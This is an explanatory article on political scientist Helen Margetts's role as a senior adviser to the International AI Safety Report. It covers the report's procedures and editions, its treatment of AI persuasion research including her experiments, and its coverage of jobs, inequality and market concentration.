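# Helen Margetts as senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report

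## What the senior advisers do, and Margetts's place among them

Helen Margetts is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology changes government, politics and public policy. According to her staff page, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Helen Margetts*, she took a degree in mathematics at Bristol and began work as a programmer and systems analyst at Rank Xerox. In 1989 she returned to university at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), where she completed a doctorate in government in 1996. She has been Professor of Society and the Internet at Oxford since 2004. From 2018 to 2025 she directed the public policy programme she had founded at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. LSE (2026) announced in June that it had appointed her professor of political science and public policy and director of its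 Data Science Institute.

Since 2024 she has also been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Senior advisers help the report's writers but do not draft it or vote on the final text. Each adviser's influence therefore depends on the report's procedure and how much of it takes place in public.

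### Origin, editions and risk classes

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver it and supplied a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Margetts attended the summit and published her reflections soon afterwards in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

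Five publications have followed. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was an interim report, ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A yearly report proved too slow to keep up with the field, so two shorter Key Updates followed that autumn, on 15 October and 25 November according to PRNewswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covers capabilities and their implications for risk, and the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covers safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report in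 February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three classes. Malicious use risks come from people who use AI to do harm, for instance by running scams, spreading disinformation or attacking computer networks. Malfunctions cause unintended harm and range from unreliable products to the possibility that society loses control of an AI system. Systemic risks come from the wide adoption of AI across society, and effects on jobs are the standard example.

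The reports have kept the same classes of risk but cover fewer topics within them. In 2024 and 2025 the systemic class had six topics: jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. By 2026 it had only jobs and human autonomy, because Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns to other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel. Margetts's subject fits this scheme awkwardly, because none of the three main reports has a heading for democracy or government. They list the manipulation of public opinion under malicious use, as something bad actors do to the public.

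### From draft to final wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, dated 1 February 2024, sets out the principles and procedures for the report. Under these rules, Bengio, as Chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report and the final say on its scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". The secretariat recruits the writing group and advises him on its composition, but he makes the appointments.

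He also appoints the senior advisers, who are to "provide direction, advice, and support to the writing group". The principles don't describe the job any further, and they don't set a number of meetings or require advisers to approve the text. The secretariat publishes the advisers' names, and both writers and advisers "assume shared credit as contributors".

The writing group sends its draft to the Expert Advisory Panel. The governments that attended Bletchley and a few international organisations nominate the panel's members. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus, and if they can't, Bengio decides. Panel members then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote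 or an appendix.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, used this right in the interim report. He objected that the tone was excessively negative and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked that future editions assess generative AI's effects on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and he called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

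The request about democratic processes falls within Margetts's field. If she had wanted the same thing, she could not have said so in the report, because only panel members have the right to a noted dissent under the principles. When an adviser fails to persuade the writers or the Chair, the disagreement can appear, at most, as one of the unattributed disputes among experts that the writers must acknowledge under the principles. An adviser's silence in the published report is therefore not evidence of agreement with it. In the interim report, the contributors wrote, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", without naming who disagreed with whom.

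The two bodies also answer to different people. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. Margetts has never held Britain's seat, which went to Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, in 2024 and to Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the science and technology department, in 2025. The US Department of Commerce supplied a panel member in 2024 and 2025, but Bengio and colleagues do not name the United States among the panel's countries in 2026. American academics still remained senior advisers, because their places depended on Bengio.

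Advisers probably had their best chance of influence in the first round, when fewer people contributed. In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio said he had restricted input to the writing group, the senior advisers and specialists needed for particular sections, including a very small number of civil society organisations. He excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. The 26 advisers outnumbered the 16 writers, and the whole group had about six months. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, said the project had done a great deal in a short time, but that its scope was narrow and its set of stakeholders limited. Bengio had already promised to widen the input. For the first full report, the secretariat took comments from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from a longer list of civil society groups.

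### Whether the rules changed

The procedures of February 2024 formally cover only the interim report and the first full report, and they call for a review and an update before any further report. The UK government's page for the principles, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records no such update. Its log runs to July 2025 and shows one change since the page was published, a new list of panel members. The page also mentions the forthcoming second full report and presents the old principles alongside it, which suggests that the secretariat kept using them.

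The 2026 report's account of its own process is a better guide to current practice than the principles are. More than 30 people now write the report under lead writers and chapter leads, roles that the principles do not mention. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

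The advisers are reviewers in the 2026 account. They read a consolidated draft, so they mostly react to choices that others have made. In 2024 they were supposed to give direction, which implies a say before the text has taken shape. The roles may differ less than this suggests, since the 2024 phrase could also cover late-stage reading and the 2026 account doesn't rule out earlier conversations between advisers and writers. But the 2026 description is more specific, and it points to a smaller role.

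Other changes are smaller. From October 2025, the contributor pages include a statement that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy. The interim report had a section on differing views, but the contents pages of the two full reports list no such section, although a panel member who disagreed could still have used a footnote.

### The adviser lists

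Margetts appears in all five publications.

| Publication | Senior advisers | Margetts's affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 26 | University of Oxford/Alan Turing Institute |
| First full report, January 2025 | 32 | University of Oxford |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 23 | University of Oxford |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 23 | University of Oxford |
| Second full report, February 2026 | 24 | University of Oxford |

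Her entry stops listing the Turing Institute after the interim report, although she kept running its public policy programme into 2025. LSE never appears because its announcement came four months after the latest list. She had already been a visiting professor at LSE's Data Science Institute during a sabbatical year from Oxford, and LSE's *Professor Helen Margetts OBE FBA* also gives her the title "Senior Adviser". That title refers to her role at the institute, not to Bengio's report, though a search for her name and "senior adviser" will turn up both.

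Turnover among the senior advisers has been considerable. Seven people joined for the first full report, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, left for a post at the US AI Safety Institute. Nine more people had left the list by October 2025, and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined for the 2026 report. Sixteen people, including Margetts, appear on every list. Bengio picks the advisers as Chair, so her long stay suggests that he found her useful, though it is very little evidence of how.

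Computer scientists dominate all five lists. Besides Hinton, they include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State. The few social scientists include Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and, until 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, an economist at the International Monetary Fund. A handful come from law and public policy, such as Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Margetts appears to be the only academic political scientist on any of the lists. Her mathematics degree and years as a programmer also make her better placed than most political scientists to follow the technical chapters.

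### What can and cannot go under her name

There appears to be no published record of what any individual adviser said about a draft, and neither the principles nor the 2026 account of the process provides for one. The contributors who describe their work on the report in public are writers. In Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (2025), for example, Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, says that he led a section on open AI models and argued there for judging such models by the risk they add to what existing technology already allows. The same article names two senior advisers, Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten, and gives their job titles, but does not describe their input.

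Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, another senior adviser, comments on the finished report in the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). She thinks the main lesson is that capabilities are growing rapidly while the effects of handing cognitive tasks to AI remain poorly understood. She does not describe what she asked the writers to change.

Margetts's Oxford and LSE profiles and LSE's announcement of June 2026 all list her public service, including the Home Office Scientific Advisory Council and the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration, but none mentions the safety report. Perhaps the work was light, or perhaps whoever wrote the biographies thought that government and UN bodies mattered more to their readers.

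Every edition also carries a disclaimer. Up to October 2025, the wording was that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair" or of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups. The Second Key Update softened this to "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 report kept that wording. The change allows that the report may represent the views of Bengio or another individual, but readers still cannot assume that it does. It is therefore accurate to write that Margetts advised on the report and shares credit for it, but not that she believes or found something because the report contains it. A claim of that kind needs support from her own words or research.

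A passage that closely matches her research would be weak evidence of her influence as an adviser, because the research could have reached the report in other ways. Writers can find her papers themselves. Bengio and colleagues thank roughly 70 informal reviewers in 2026, including Kobi Hackenburg, with whom she has run experiments on AI persuasion. The Alan Turing Institute commented on drafts as an organisation, and one of its researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis, has been in the writing group for all three main reports.

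## Manipulation of public opinion in the report, and Margetts's experiments

Of all the sections in the three main reports, the one on manipulation comes closest to discussing democracy and is also the closest to Margetts's own research. In May 2024 it covered political disinformation, but by February 2026 it had broadened to almost any AI-generated content that changes what people believe or do, including conversations with companion apps. The May 2024 and February 2026 reports both cite her persuasion research.

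### The case in May 2024

In the interim report, Bengio and the writing group define disinformation as false information generated or spread to mislead. General-purpose AI can write text that readers can't distinguish from human writing, and it can make convincing images, audio and video very cheaply. The writers thought that people had recently used deepfakes to defame opponents in several national elections, though they found little scientific evidence about the effect.

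Early experiments suggested that AI-written political messages could shift readers' opinions somewhat. But the writers found "only limited evidence" that microtargeted messages, which are tailored to a person or group using data about them, such as details from social media, worked better than generic ones from the same kind of AI. One of the two studies they cite for this is a preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and Margetts.

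The writers were more worried about conversation. Salvi and colleagues (2024) had people debate either a human or an AI system and found the AI as persuasive as the humans. Costello and colleagues (2024) had an AI system argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. After three turns, their belief had fallen by 15–20%, and the change lasted up to two months. The writers concluded that conversational AI might have a "very powerful persuasive effect".

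Their last concern was that if AI-generated material is everywhere, people might come to believe less of what they see, true or false. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then dismiss it as AI-made, which researchers call the "liars' dividend". Experiments on persuasion can't measure this harm because it doesn't require anybody to believe a false message.

The report added two caveats. It found little evidence that large disinformation campaigns work, with or without AI. It also said that getting fake content in front of millions of people may be harder than making it, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in 2023. Research on "cheapfakes", crude edits that need no general-purpose AI, supported this point by suggesting that they may do as much harm as deepfakes. Social media platforms also limit the reach of suspected disinformation, although their algorithms often reward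 engagement over accuracy.

Narayanan, like Margetts, was a senior adviser, so research by two advisers supports the cautious side of the 2024 section.

### What the first full report changed

In January 2025, Bengio and the writing group dropped "disinformation" from the title and said more bluntly that there was no scientific consensus on how much impact to expect. They cited a review of 99 studies of fake news by Miró-Llinares and Aguerri. Only eight of the studies had tried to measure direct impacts, and those generally found that fake news spread little and mostly within particular groups. A diagram in the section shows the stages between a wish to manipulate the public and an effect on society. It shows strong evidence for the ability to make the content and very little for the later stages. In the caption, the writers attributed the gap to missing research "rather than a proven ineffectiveness"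 of such campaigns.

In an experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues (2024), participants rated AI-generated fake news as about 20% less accurate than fake news written by people, but they shared both at about the same rate, roughly 12%. People evidently have reasons for sharing news other than believing it.

The writers removed the sentence on microtargeting, along with its citation of Hackenburg and Margetts. They replaced it with a second result from Salvi and colleagues, which the interim report had left out: the AI debater was more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent. The evidence was in conflict, but the writers did not spell that out until 2026, so a reader of the two earlier editions could easily conclude that it had turned in favour of microtargeting.

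The 2025 report's section on manipulation cites nothing by Margetts. The neighbouring section on harm to individuals cites a survey of 1,403 UK adults that she conducted with Sippy, Enock and Bright. Women were more likely than men to say they feared becoming a target of deepfake pornography, scams or other harmful deepfakes. The report cautions that the sample was limited and not globally representative.

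### The current statement

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues renamed the section "Influence and manipulation". They distinguish manipulation, or influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about where the line falls. Most persuasion experiments can't settle this because they measure how far opinions move. Unless someone checks the model's claims, accurate and fabricated arguments that shift opinion equally get the same score.

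The report now makes a stronger main claim, that AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans and can match experts in writing static text. Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written propaganda shifted opinion by about 21 percentage points and real covert propaganda by about 23. In a trivia study by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), AI systems moved people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders.

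Bengio and colleagues are less hopeful about defences than about measurement. Labelling content as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive, and people who know AI well or use it often are as easy to deceive as anyone else. They also say research has shifted from mass broadcasting towards subtler problems, such as chatbots that flatter users or exploit their emotions.

### Microtargeting: a small effect

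Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal article 2024) gave little support to the fear that AI would make microtargeting work. Teeny and Matz objected that researchers should ask when personalisation helps, not whether it does. Hackenburg and Margetts published a reply calling for more robust measurement. The disagreement was real, since experiments elsewhere had found gains of about 3 percentage points from personalisation.

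A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), has since narrowed it by testing three ways of giving a model information about the person it was talking to. The simplest put the person's starting opinion, and their reasons for it, into the prompt. The other two used training data that also included nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. The pooled effect of personalisation was 0.43 percentage points, and no single method added more than one point. The study had enough participants to detect an effect this small, so the best reading is that this kind of personalisation has a real but very small effect.

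This doesn't rule out larger effects from richer data. Nine details and a short explanation are much less than a chatbot could learn from months of private conversation, and Bengio and colleagues report that longer and more personal interaction seems to make AI content more persuasive.

### What did make models more persuasive

*Levers* has ten authors, of whom Margetts is the eighth. Five of the others list an affiliation with the UK AI Security Institute, which also helps provide the International AI Safety Report's secretariat.

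The study consists of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. They had to stay for two turns to earn their fee and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. A ten-point effect means that average agreement is ten points higher, for example 60 instead of 50, not that one person in ten changed sides.

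GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then compared what made one model or conversation more persuasive than another.

| What changed | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
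| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, developers' own models | 0.63 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes identical post-training (further training after the main run). Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points among these models, but the researchers found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

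The researchers tried two methods of post-training for persuasion. One trained a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which had almost no effect. The other used more than 56,000 conversations to build a reward model, a second system that predicts how far a reply will move the listener. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the older GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may not need access to a frontier company's best model.

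The prompts, assigned at random, tested eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less effective than that basic prompt. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, though the correlation behind this estimate has a very wide margin of error.

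Those claims were often wrong. The team assessed 466,769 claims using language models and professional fact-checkers, and found that the methods that increased persuasion also systematically reduced accuracy. This doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones. A simpler explanation is that a model runs out of accurate claims when it has to produce 25 in a short chat, as the newer GPT-4o did with the facts-and-evidence prompt. Either way, the result is bad for public debate, because the listener hears a confident list and has no time to check it.

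The study is limited to British crowd-workers, their self-reported opinions, and issues rather than candidates. It also has no human persuaders for comparison.

### How the writers used her papers

The 2026 section cites a third persuasion study that Margetts co-authored, *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025). Its 25,982 participants each read a single message.

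| Edition | Work | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, 2024 | Microtargeting preprint | Only limited evidence that microtargeted messages beat generic AI-written ones |
| First full report, 2025 | Deepfake survey | Women are more likely than men to fear deepfakes |
| Second full report, 2026 | Reply to Teeny and Matz | AI-generated content can change opinions; personalisation has small or null effects |
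| Second full report, 2026 | Single-message study | AI is at least as convincing as non-expert humans (9 points against 8) |
| Second full report, 2026 | *Levers*, by Hackenburg and colleagues | AI-generated content can change opinions, sometimes durably; larger models persuade more; training on persuasive success adds to the effect; personalisation has small or null effects; it is unclear how AI manipulation works and whether AI instils true and false beliefs equally well |

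The selection of findings is a little odd. Bengio and colleagues put the effect of scale at 1.8 points per tenfold increase in computing power, which matches the result for the open models with identical post-training. That is the cleanest comparison, but they omit that size made no reliable difference among the companies' own models, which most people use. They cite the single-message study only for its comparison with humans and leave out the diminishing returns in its title. The two findings on scale are compatible, since a fixed gain per tenfold increase means that each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

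The larger omission is that the 2026 section doesn't report the loss of accuracy, which *Levers* presents as one of its main results, even though Hackenburg and another co-author, Luke Hewitt, were informal reviewers of that edition. The citations show only that Margetts's research informed the evidence.

### From an experiment to an election

The case for concern is that a short conversation moves opinions by around ten points, a good part of the change remains a month later, the cost is tiny, and many elections are decided by a few percentage points.

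But the effects shrink quickly outside the experiment. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in twenty to talk to a persuasive model, and a ten-point shift in their opinion fades to four points by polling day. Average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, on one issue, without counting any response from the other side. To affect the election, some of those voters would also have to care enough about the issue to change their vote, and *Levers* did not measure votes.

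Sceptics add that participants were paid to take part, so the experiments had their attention, which is what campaigns find hardest to get. Bengio and colleagues list further reasons why manipulation may be harder in real life: reaching people often costs more than making the content, a mistaken belief has real consequences for the person who holds it, and people hear competing views. They note that AI companies investigating influence operations on their systems found little sign that people widely shared the output. Only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was AI-generated, though that figure comes from Meta's account of the 2024 elections and excludes content that nobody flagged.

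The sceptics have the stronger argument about 2024, but their point about distribution fits posts and videos better than chatbots. Someone who posts a fake video has to find an audience, whereas a popular assistant already has one. Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) cites evidence that people discuss politics with chatbots and that these exchanges can shift their views, as well as reports that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters. With chatbots, the person best placed to sway opinion may be whoever controls a widely used model's instructions and post-training, and that person would not need to distribute anything.

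The same paper goes beyond the 2026 report on how persuasive AI can be. Its first study compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. This weakens the objection that a campaign could simply hire skilled people, who are also scarce and can hold only so many conversations a day. The study provides much less evidence about how many voters AI would reach or how many would stay to listen.

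Only a field study that tried to change people's opinions before a real vote could fill that gap. Bengio and colleagues warn that ethical concerns make realistic tests of manipulation hard to run.

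## Jobs, inequality and concentrated power in the report

Unlike manipulation, the report's systemic risks can arise without anyone intending harm. The first full report, from January 2025, covers them in the most detail. Bengio and the writing group classify bias as a malfunction instead, although it too can harm whole groups of people.

### Jobs and wages

AI can raise one worker's pay and lower another's. If it makes translators faster and customers then buy much more translation, translators may earn more. If customers want only as much as before, fewer translators can supply it. Some of the people who lose work may find jobs in growing parts of the economy or in new kinds of work. The result depends on how fast AI improves and businesses adopt it, and on how demand for human labour responds.

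Bengio and the writing group cite an estimate that current systems could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. "Affect" covers helping workers as well as replacing them, so the estimate isn't a forecast of job losses. The measured effects were much smaller. Four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs posted on one online labour market by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. Customer service agents who used AI became 14% more productive on average.

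AI's effects on inequality may partly cancel out. In many office jobs the least experienced workers gain most from AI, which narrows the gaps within an occupation. But highly paid occupations have more tasks that AI can speed up, and in one simulation AI widened wage inequality between high- and low-income occupations by 10% within a decade. Automation can also move income from workers to the owners of capital. People who lose their jobs involuntarily may never fully recover. Even after they find new work, their pay is lower by an estimated 5% to 30% for as long as 20 years.

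By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could draw on national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. Both findings can be true because young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to change national employment much. Economists still disagree about the long-run effect on employment, largely because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people.

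### The global divide in AI research

The main cause of the divide is the cost of computing power. In November 2024 a top AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, and developers typically used thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Ten thousand chips at the lower price cost $200 million, excluding electricity and staff. Bengio and the writing group report that 56% of notable general-purpose models in 2023 came from the United States. For 2024, Bengio and colleagues put the American share of notable AI models at 64.5% and China's at 24.2%, though the two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of model.

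Researchers in poorer countries therefore tend to build on open-weight models, which anyone can download, developed in richer countries. These models are less accurate in many non-Western languages because those languages make up less of their training data. Skilled people also move to where the industry already is. Technology companies outsource much of their data labelling to low- and middle-income countries, often on insecure contracts. Some labellers have to look at graphic content, which can cause post-traumatic stress.

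It is unclear what would narrow the gap. Bengio and the writing group found no evidence that digital skills programmes lead a country to produce significant AI models. They also couldn't tell whether new computing centres would attract specialists or stand unused for lack of them.

### One fault, many services

High costs also explain why so few companies lead the market. A developer pays once to train a model and can then spread the cost over millions of customers, whose data may help train the next model. The infrastructure is concentrated too, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlling 67% of cloud computing. Bengio and the writing group worry about the power this gives a few companies, and about "single points of failure", parts whose breakdown disrupts a whole system. They give the example of a security flaw in a dominant model that exposes banks and government agencies at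 the same time.

An ordinary bug could do similar damage. Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarise referral letters, a city council uses it to sort benefit claims, and a bank uses it to screen payments. They buy from three software firms, but all three firms rent the same model from one developer. An update then causes the model to sometimes skip the last row of a table. The developer's tests miss the fault because nobody can test every use of a general-purpose system in advance.

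The next morning a hospital summary leaves out a drug allergy, the council turns down people whose latest payslip has vanished, and the bank lets through a payment it should have stopped. Each organisation sees a few errors and looks for the cause in its own software. By the time someone connects the errors, staff at all three have acted on bad information. Switching the model off would halt all three services, and a backup supplier wouldn't help if it rents the same model. The developer can repair the version it hosts, but the council still has to find and reopen its wrong decisions. If the firms had used copies of an open-weight model, the developer couldn't even make sure every copy was repaired.

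Sharing a model can make services fail together without increasing the total number of failures. Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of a serious fault each month. The expected number of failures is 0.1 whether they use one model or ten. With ten models that fail independently, the chance that all ten services fail together is one in a hundred billion billion. With one shared model, it is one in a hundred. Months with a failure become rarer, but when one occurs, no working service is left to cover for the others.

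Using models from several developers may help less than this arithmetic suggests, because Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Nobody knows how large the risk is, and in 2025 Bengio and the writing group found no established method for modelling how such a failure would spread through society.

### Bias and privacy

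Bias often starts with the training data, which over-represent English and Western cultures and reflect past discrimination. The people who label the data add their own assumptions, and developers may sell the model for use somewhere different from where the data were collected. Bengio and the writing group give the example that a system meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi won't work as expected if its data come from mothers in urban Canada. They cite studies in which models that screened CVs often favoured White women's names over Black women's, and others in which models responded differently to African American English. Some early evidence suggests that a model's political bias can influence its users' opinions.

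Removing bias is hard partly because people define fairness differently and the definitions can conflict. If two groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect scoring system can't make equally reliable predictions for both groups and also have the same rate of each kind of error in both. Some researchers reply that a system can nearly satisfy several definitions at once with little loss of accuracy. Attempts to correct bias can also go too far. Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure diversity without foreseeing such requests.

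The privacy risks come from training, everyday use and deliberate abuse. Models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have reconstructed entire training examples. An assistant with access to medical records or private messages may leak them. A stalker or a government could use AI to infer facts about someone from scattered traces online, and removing names from the data doesn't reliably prevent this.

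Bengio and the writing group don't estimate the overall harm to privacy. At the end of 2024 they knew of no widespread violations, and no major AI vendor had reported a high-profile leak of user data. That is only mildly reassuring, because victims often don't know that anyone has misused their information, and the harm may come years after a company collected the data.

### Why companies and governments struggle to respond

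The 2025 edition has a separate section on the social and economic obstacles to managing these risks, much of it about competition. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, but answering one more query costs a few cents, so a company that takes the lead can serve a huge market at little extra expense. A rival that holds back a model for more safety tests may lose that market. Bengio and the writing group cite research on other industries with similar economics, including early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety. They acknowledge that nobody had directly studied safety spending in the AI market, and that releasing a dangerous product can ruin a company's reputation.

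A few companies can dominate the market and still compete too hard with each other, as long as they are fighting over who will win. Once hospitals and banks depend on a company, it may also take bigger risks because it expects the government to rescue it, though the evidence for this effect in other industries is mixed.

Many of the harms fall on people other than the developer, as with pollution, and the victims may find it hard to get compensation. Developers can't fully explain why a model produced a given output, and they often keep their training data and methods secret, so it is difficult to show who was at fault.

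Governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their rules may turn out to be useless. If they wait for proof, the harm may already have spread, as when cheating with AI in education went from negligible to widespread within a year. Much of the expertise they need is inside AI companies. Rules can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

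### What changed between editions

| Topic | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Own section | Own section | Own section |
| Global AI divide | Own section | Own section | No section; inequality between countries comes under jobs |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Own section | Own section | No section; single points of failure come under risk management |
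| Environment, privacy, copyright | Own sections | Own sections | No sections |
| Bias | Under malfunctions | Under malfunctions | No section |
| Human autonomy | No section | No section | New section |
| Societal resilience | No section | No section | New section under risk management |

The new section on human autonomy is about people's ability to form their own goals and act on them. Its evidence is mostly about individuals. In one study, after three months of working with AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Bengio and colleagues call the possibility that such effects could together damage whole institutions "highly speculative".

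One response to risk is to build societal resilience, the ability to resist a shock, keep working through it, recover and adapt. For job losses, this could mean spotting vulnerable occupations early, paying unemployment insurance and retraining people. There is little evidence yet on which measures work for shocks caused by AI, and the studies of retraining that Bengio and colleagues cite had mixed results.

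Bengio and colleagues chose to focus the 2026 edition on "emerging risks" because the evidence dilemma is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". This is a reasonable argument for dropping bias and privacy, which the previous edition had listed among the well-established harms. It works less well for market concentration. In 2025 the writers had found no reliable way to predict how one model's failure would spread, so the topic should have fitted the new focus on poorly understood risks. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the subjects of the 2026 edition in his foreword, although it no longer has a section.

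### What the report leaves out

Bengio and the writing group say they don't try to assess every effect of AI on society, and they leave out most of its benefits. They also exclude narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, except where evidence about it helps to explain general-purpose systems. Many of the systems that predict reoffending, recognise faces or monitor warehouse workers are narrow, so the report covers only some of the ways algorithms affect defendants or employees.

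The writers make no policy recommendations either. They can tell a minister that the evidence on retraining is mixed, but not whether to fund retraining. This probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support the project.

Governments appear in the report mostly as regulators or possible victims of a failure, with only scattered remarks on their own use of AI. In 2025, Bengio and the writing group mentioned audits of AI in criminal justice and the danger of governments using AI for censorship. In the 2026 discussion of resilience, Bengio and colleagues go a little further. They suggest that AI could help overstretched public agencies and let citizens contribute to decisions more continuously, but that governments could also use it for surveillance and social control. No edition has a section on how well public agencies use general-purpose AI or how citizens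 can challenge the results, which are central questions in Margetts's field.

Ciarán Seoighe's dissent in the interim report is the clearest published criticism of how thinly the report covers society. Bengio did not answer Seoighe directly, but he replied in general terms in his closing note in the same publication, saying that the writers had too little time to treat every issue in depth and that future editions would have to balance breadth against depth. He promised more on the AI divide and the environment, which both had full sections in 2025 but no longer do. Seoighe's request about human rights has had a modest result, since the 2026 edition lists the European Union's fundamental rights impact assessments among methods for analysing risk.

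The opposite criticism, that the report covered too much, may have influenced the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", which suggests that some of the people consulted wanted a tighter focus, but they don't say who. Leaving AI's broader effects to other bodies works only if those bodies cover them well, and a policymaker who reads only the 2026 edition will learn little about bias, privacy or who controls the technology.

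## What Margetts has said in public

Margetts does not appear to have said anything substantial in public about the International AI Safety Report or her work on it. The launch of the interim report in May 2024 was an obvious occasion to comment. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, includes remarks from 14 contributors. Andrew Yao called the report "timely and authoritative". Marietje Schaake wanted political leaders to deal with present harms such as bias and disinformation while preparing for more powerful systems. Two other senior advisers, Nick Jennings and John McDermid, also commented. Margetts did not, though the government may not have asked her.

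Margetts came closest to commenting publicly on the International AI Safety Report in February 2025, shortly after the first full report came out. She posted on Bluesky about a panel in Paris called "Advancing the Science of AI Safety", with Bengio and another senior adviser, Alondra Nelson. She praised its "free and frank discussion of open source models" but didn't mention the report.

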